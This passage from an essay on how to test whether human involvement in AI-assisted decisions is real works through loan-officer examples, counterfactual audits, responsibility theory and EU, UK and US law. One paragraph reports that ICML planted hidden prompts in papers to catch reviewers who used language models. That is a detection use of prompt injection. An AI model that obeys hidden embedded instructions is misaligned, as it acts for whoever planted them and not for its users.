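The tester can also check for a coherent pattern, as with Matilda. An officer who rejects an applicant owing $20,000 should reject the same applicant owing $25,000. The tester can distinguish receptivity from reactivity by asking for a written reason. An officer who notes that the employer is closing and approves the loan anyway has understood the fact but decided on some other basis, perhaps a sales target.

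Altering the facts of a case won't by itself distinguish the officer from her model, because a good model also changes its answer when a debt figure changes. The tester needs new kinds of case, such as applicants from a town that has just flooded or with an occupation that didn't exist when the model was trained. The tester gives 50 of these to the officer and to a model frozen a year earlier. Suppose they disagree on 20, and a panel of experienced officers who don't know which answer is whose prefers hers in 16. By chance, the panel would prefer hers in 16 or more less than 1% of the time. Her 0.5% on the replacement test would then have missed her ability to depart from her habits when they stop working. If the panel preferred the model's answers as often as hers, her departures would be no better than noise.

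Michael McKenna and Paul Russell point out that Fischer and Ravizza's theory allows us to blame someone for ignoring one reason on the evidence that they would have responded to others. The same problem applies to this test, because an officer who reacts to a closing factory may still ignore the signs of fraud that she ignored last March. Fischer and Ravizza also hold that reacting to any one reason shows a general capacity to react, but McKenna replies that some people may react only to very strong reasons. A tester should therefore vary the strength of the evidence, because an officer who overrules the AI only when fraud is obvious offers little protection.

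Another objection from those who wouldn't count predictable contributions is that a program can respond to reasons too. If the newest AI handles the 50 unfamiliar cases as well as the officer does, her ability to depart from habit is also replaceable. This objection is fair for those 50 cases but weaker for situations nobody has thought to test, where two judges of different kinds are less likely to make the same mistake than two of the same kind.

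### Who understands and answers for the decision

The fourth answer is that the size of the human share is the wrong thing to measure. In the earlier peer-review example, Ye asks whether a reviewer can defend a criticism, whoever wrote it. Ye argues that a record of contributions can't show whether the AI's part was legitimate, how much credit a person should lose for it, or who must repair any harm the decision does. The answers depend on the duties that come with the job.

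In 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference, ran one reviewing track that prohibited language models and another that allowed limited help. It later reported using hidden prompts to find reviews that broke the stricter policy, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye objects that detecting a model's involvement reveals little about which judgements the reviewer had handed over or whether the reviewer could defend them. Ye wants institutions to specify instead which judgements someone must take responsibility for. In peer review these could include a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation.

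This standard can reverse the ranking of the two loan officers. The Predictable officer might be able to explain all 200 of her decisions, because she applies a method she understands. The Informed officer, whose decisions a model can't reproduce, might explain some rejections only by saying that the employer sounded nervous on the phone. She has the larger human share by the replacement test but could be worse at answering for her decisions.

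The weakness of this approach is that a person can answer for a decision without having had any power over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator of the Switch hybrid could study each file, explain the AI's reasoning, sign her name and take the blame, even though she can't change any answer. Ye recognises this danger. Douer and Meyer base their responsibility measure on the premise that meaningful involvement requires the person to have some causal effect on the outcome. They call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading because the human's share is often small even when the person has major functions.

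Ownership can therefore add to the tests but can't replace them. A regulator could first shuffle the officer's answers to check that their content affects the decisions, which would exclude the Switch hybrid. The regulator could then question her about a sample of decisions, to exclude an officer who passes on answers she doesn't understand.

### Whether a model of the person can count as human input

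If the model gives the same answer as the officer in 195 of 200 cases, a firm may ask why its output shouldn't count as her own. People already act through standing instructions. An investor can tell a broker to sell a share if it falls below a certain price, and the sale is the investor's decision even if they are asleep when it happens. The officer could likewise train a model of herself, check it and authorise it to decide in her name.

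Aaronson discusses a version of this idea in which the copying is perfect. A machine that could predict everything a person did might have to contain, in effect, a second copy of them. It would then be less clear that something else had anticipated the person's choice, since the copy would have made the same choice for the same reasons. A model trained on loan files is far from such a copy, because it reproduces only the link between files and answers and none of the officer's other thoughts, including any that would lead her to refuse.

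Even an exact match wouldn't settle who made the decision. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines that someone brainwashes Beth overnight into a near duplicate of Ann. Both women then act the same way from the same values, but Beth doesn't seem free in the way Ann is, because she didn't develop those values herself. Fischer and Ravizza explain the difference by requiring people to take ownership of the mechanism behind their actions. To do so, people must see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly hold them to account, and reach these beliefs without being tricked. A loan officer might take ownership of a model she had studied and chosen to use, but she wouldn't have taken ownership of one her employer had built from her logs without telling her.

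Consent is therefore a minimum condition, but it doesn't last indefinitely, because people change. Suppose a model trained up to January matches 195 of the officer's 200 answers that month and 175 the following January, while a new model trained on the year's decisions matches 195. She is as predictable as before, but her policy has changed, and the old model would give about 20 answers per 200 that she no longer agrees with. A firm using the old model could notice this only if it kept collecting real answers from her.

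She would also need the authority to change her mind, which means being able to see a case before the decision takes effect, overrule the model and withdraw it. If she has these powers and sometimes uses them, her interventions are ordinary human input, and the tester can measure them as such. The model's remaining decisions are better treated as earlier influence, like that of the people who choose an AI's training data. If she has no such powers, the system gets no human input when it decides and is a pure AI. Under a looser rule, a lender could use models of retired officers for decades and still count as a hybrid.

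### What existing law requires

No major jurisdiction has a rule that favours hybrids over pure AI, but several have had to decide when a person's involvement is real. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. Having someone routinely apply an automatic result without actually influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

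In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal to lend to a woman. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score almost always led to refusal. That evidence comes from ordinary records, so, like the clinic's log in the first section, it can't show whether the bank followed the score or reached the same conclusions independently.

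In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on lawsuits involving the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. In effect, the ruling required Uber to prove that its staff affected the decisions, which is sensible because only the firm can run the tests. The court also applied Article 22 to automated profiling of Ola's drivers.

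The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. California's privacy regulator has more specific rules, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. From January 2027, they apply to existing uses of automated systems in significant decisions. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

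A reviewer with full authority to overrule a program may be unable to use it if she has never learned to doubt the program. Her position would resemble that of Danielle, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Danielle's father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so some earlier compatibilists would have said she could have done so. The example counts against their view because she couldn't have wanted to. Inserting bad decisions, as with the Switch hybrid, shows whether the reviewer can use her authority.

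Copyright law addresses a related question about creative work. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give a person enough control over an AI's output to make them its author. People can still claim any parts they wrote themselves that remain perceptible in the result, and any creative changes they made to AI material or creative arrangement of it. One of the Office's reasons was that the same prompt can produce many different outputs. This is close to running an ablation test in reverse, by holding the human input fixed and observing how much the output still varies.

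None of these texts requires a counterfactual test or a check on whether a program could have given the same answers as the person. "Actual influence" in the European guidance comes closest to requiring a counterfactual test, because a shuffling test would be a natural way to check for it. The Predictable officer has authority, competence and the whole file, so her 200 decisions should qualify under the European, British and Californian standards. But these standards apply to each decision separately, so the 800 loans that the AI decides alone would still count as automated.

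### Pass marks and other designs

The simplest rule grants hybrid status to any system that reaches a pass mark. The table applies a pass mark of 5% of decisions to the four hybrids.

| Test | Idle | Switch | Predictable | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, with the system's own fallback | 0%, fails | 100%, passes | 10%, passes | 10%, passes |
| Shuffling | 0%, fails | 0%, fails | 10%, passes | 10%, passes |
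| Replacement | 0%, fails | 0%, fails | 0.5%, fails | 8%, passes |

A mark based on removing the human is easy to explain and check, but it gives the best score to a system whose operator only presses a button. A regulator could exclude such a system by requiring the AI's answer as the fallback when the human is removed, or by using shuffling.

Replacement excludes the Switch and the Predictable hybrids and would suit a regulator who thinks that reproducible contributions shouldn't count. However, the result depends on the model. If a better one matched 160 of the Informed officer's 200 answers instead of 120, her hybrid would fall from 8% to 4% and lose its status, although she had done nothing differently. A rule designed to keep people involved as AI improves would then withdraw its support because AI had improved. The result also depends on how consistent she is. In the earlier example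 where she repeated 82% of her own answers, only 44 to 60 of the 80 changed decisions reflected something stable about her. Counting just those would put her between 4.4% and 6%, a range that includes the threshold.

With any pass mark, the reward also depends entirely on crossing the threshold. If status is worth $100,000 a year, a firm that moves from 4.9% to 5% gains the whole amount, and going on to 15% adds nothing. A sliding scale avoids this by paying for each percentage point. At $5,000 a point on the replacement test, the Predictable hybrid would earn $2,500 and the Informed hybrid $40,000, but the coin-flipper would earn $50,000. Because a scale gives firms a reason to add noise at every level, it needs a deduction for inconsistency, and preferably a check that the person's departures from the model improve results.

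Another design is to audit contested cases instead of setting a threshold for the overall percentage. Suppose a system sends only 20 of 1,000 cases to a person. Shuffling or replacing her answers can change at most 2% of the system's decisions, so it can't reach 5% however well she decides, even though those cases may matter most. Among the cases that reach the officers in the two referral hybrids, shuffling changes 50% of answers in both, while replacement changes 2.5% in the Predictable hybrid and 40% in the Informed one. An auditor could draw 60 contested cases, shuffle some answers, alter the facts in other files and question the officer about the rest. This takes skilled people and gives rough figures. Even if all 60 cases were used for one test, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The auditor also has to choose the contested cases, because the firm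 could pick easy ones, and could perhaps do so by finding where a second AI disagrees with the firm's.

For a rule meant to keep a human check on AI, the best of these designs seems to be audits of contested cases combined with a minimum score on shuffling. The Idle and Switch hybrids fail this test, while the Predictable hybrid can pass if its officer responds to altered facts and unfamiliar cases. The replacement score would still be worth publishing because it shows how much of the work a program could take over, but a hybrid's status wouldn't depend on how good that year's model was. A rule meant only to reward better decisions should use the outcome effect instead, and would often favour the pure AI.

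### Errors, privacy and who trains the model

A test will misjudge some systems whose true rates are close to the pass mark. With 200 test cases and a mark of 5%, a hybrid whose true rate is 6% fails 23% of the time, and one whose true rate is 4% passes 28% of the time. With 1,000 cases, these error rates fall to about 8% and 7%. The noise floor also has to be subtracted before a score is compared with the mark. If two unaltered runs differ on 4% of cases, as in the earlier example, even the Idle hybrid will score about 4%.

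How many errors a regulator should tolerate depends on what they cost. Let *q* be the probability that a system's human part is real, *F* the cost of refusing status to a real hybrid, and *G* the cost of granting it to a sham. Refusing has an expected cost of *qF* and granting has one of (1 − *q*)*G*, so granting is better when

*q* > *G* / (*F* + *G*)

If a wrong refusal costs $300,000 in lost business and jobs and a wrong grant costs $100,000 in tax, the regulator should grant status whenever *q* is above 25%. If status allows a system to make medical decisions, a sham could do far more damage, so the threshold should be much higher.

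The share of shams among applicants also affects how many of the firms that fail are honest. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are shams, and a test catches 70% of shams but fails 5% of real hybrids. It fails 14 shams and 4 real hybrids, so 22% of the firms that fail are honest. An appeal with a larger sample would cost little compared with closing down honest firms.

The replacement test also depends on who builds the model, because a firm that needs a high replacement score benefits from an inaccurate model. If its model matched only 150 of the Predictable officer's 200 answers, replacing the officer with the model would change 50 decisions, and the hybrid would reach exactly 5%. The regulator could have an independent auditor train several models, check that the most accurate one beats simple baselines on held-out cases, and use that one.

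The auditor then holds a model that can stand in for a named employee, along with the applicants' financial records. Her employer could use the model to dismiss her, or to work out how to present a file so that she approves it. Asking for her consent offers limited protection, since few employees can refuse without worrying about their jobs. It would be safer to train the model on the firm's own secure machines under the auditor's control, release only the number of changed decisions, and delete the model afterwards.

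Heavy monitoring can also make the evidence less reliable. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but hid it from colleagues who might think them lazy. Loan officers who expect to lose pay for consulting a chatbot will consult it on their own phones, and the log will record the chatbot's judgement as theirs. Ye recommends letting people disclose such help without an automatic penalty. An audit that followed this advice would use an officer's disclosures to interpret her results, but never to fail her.
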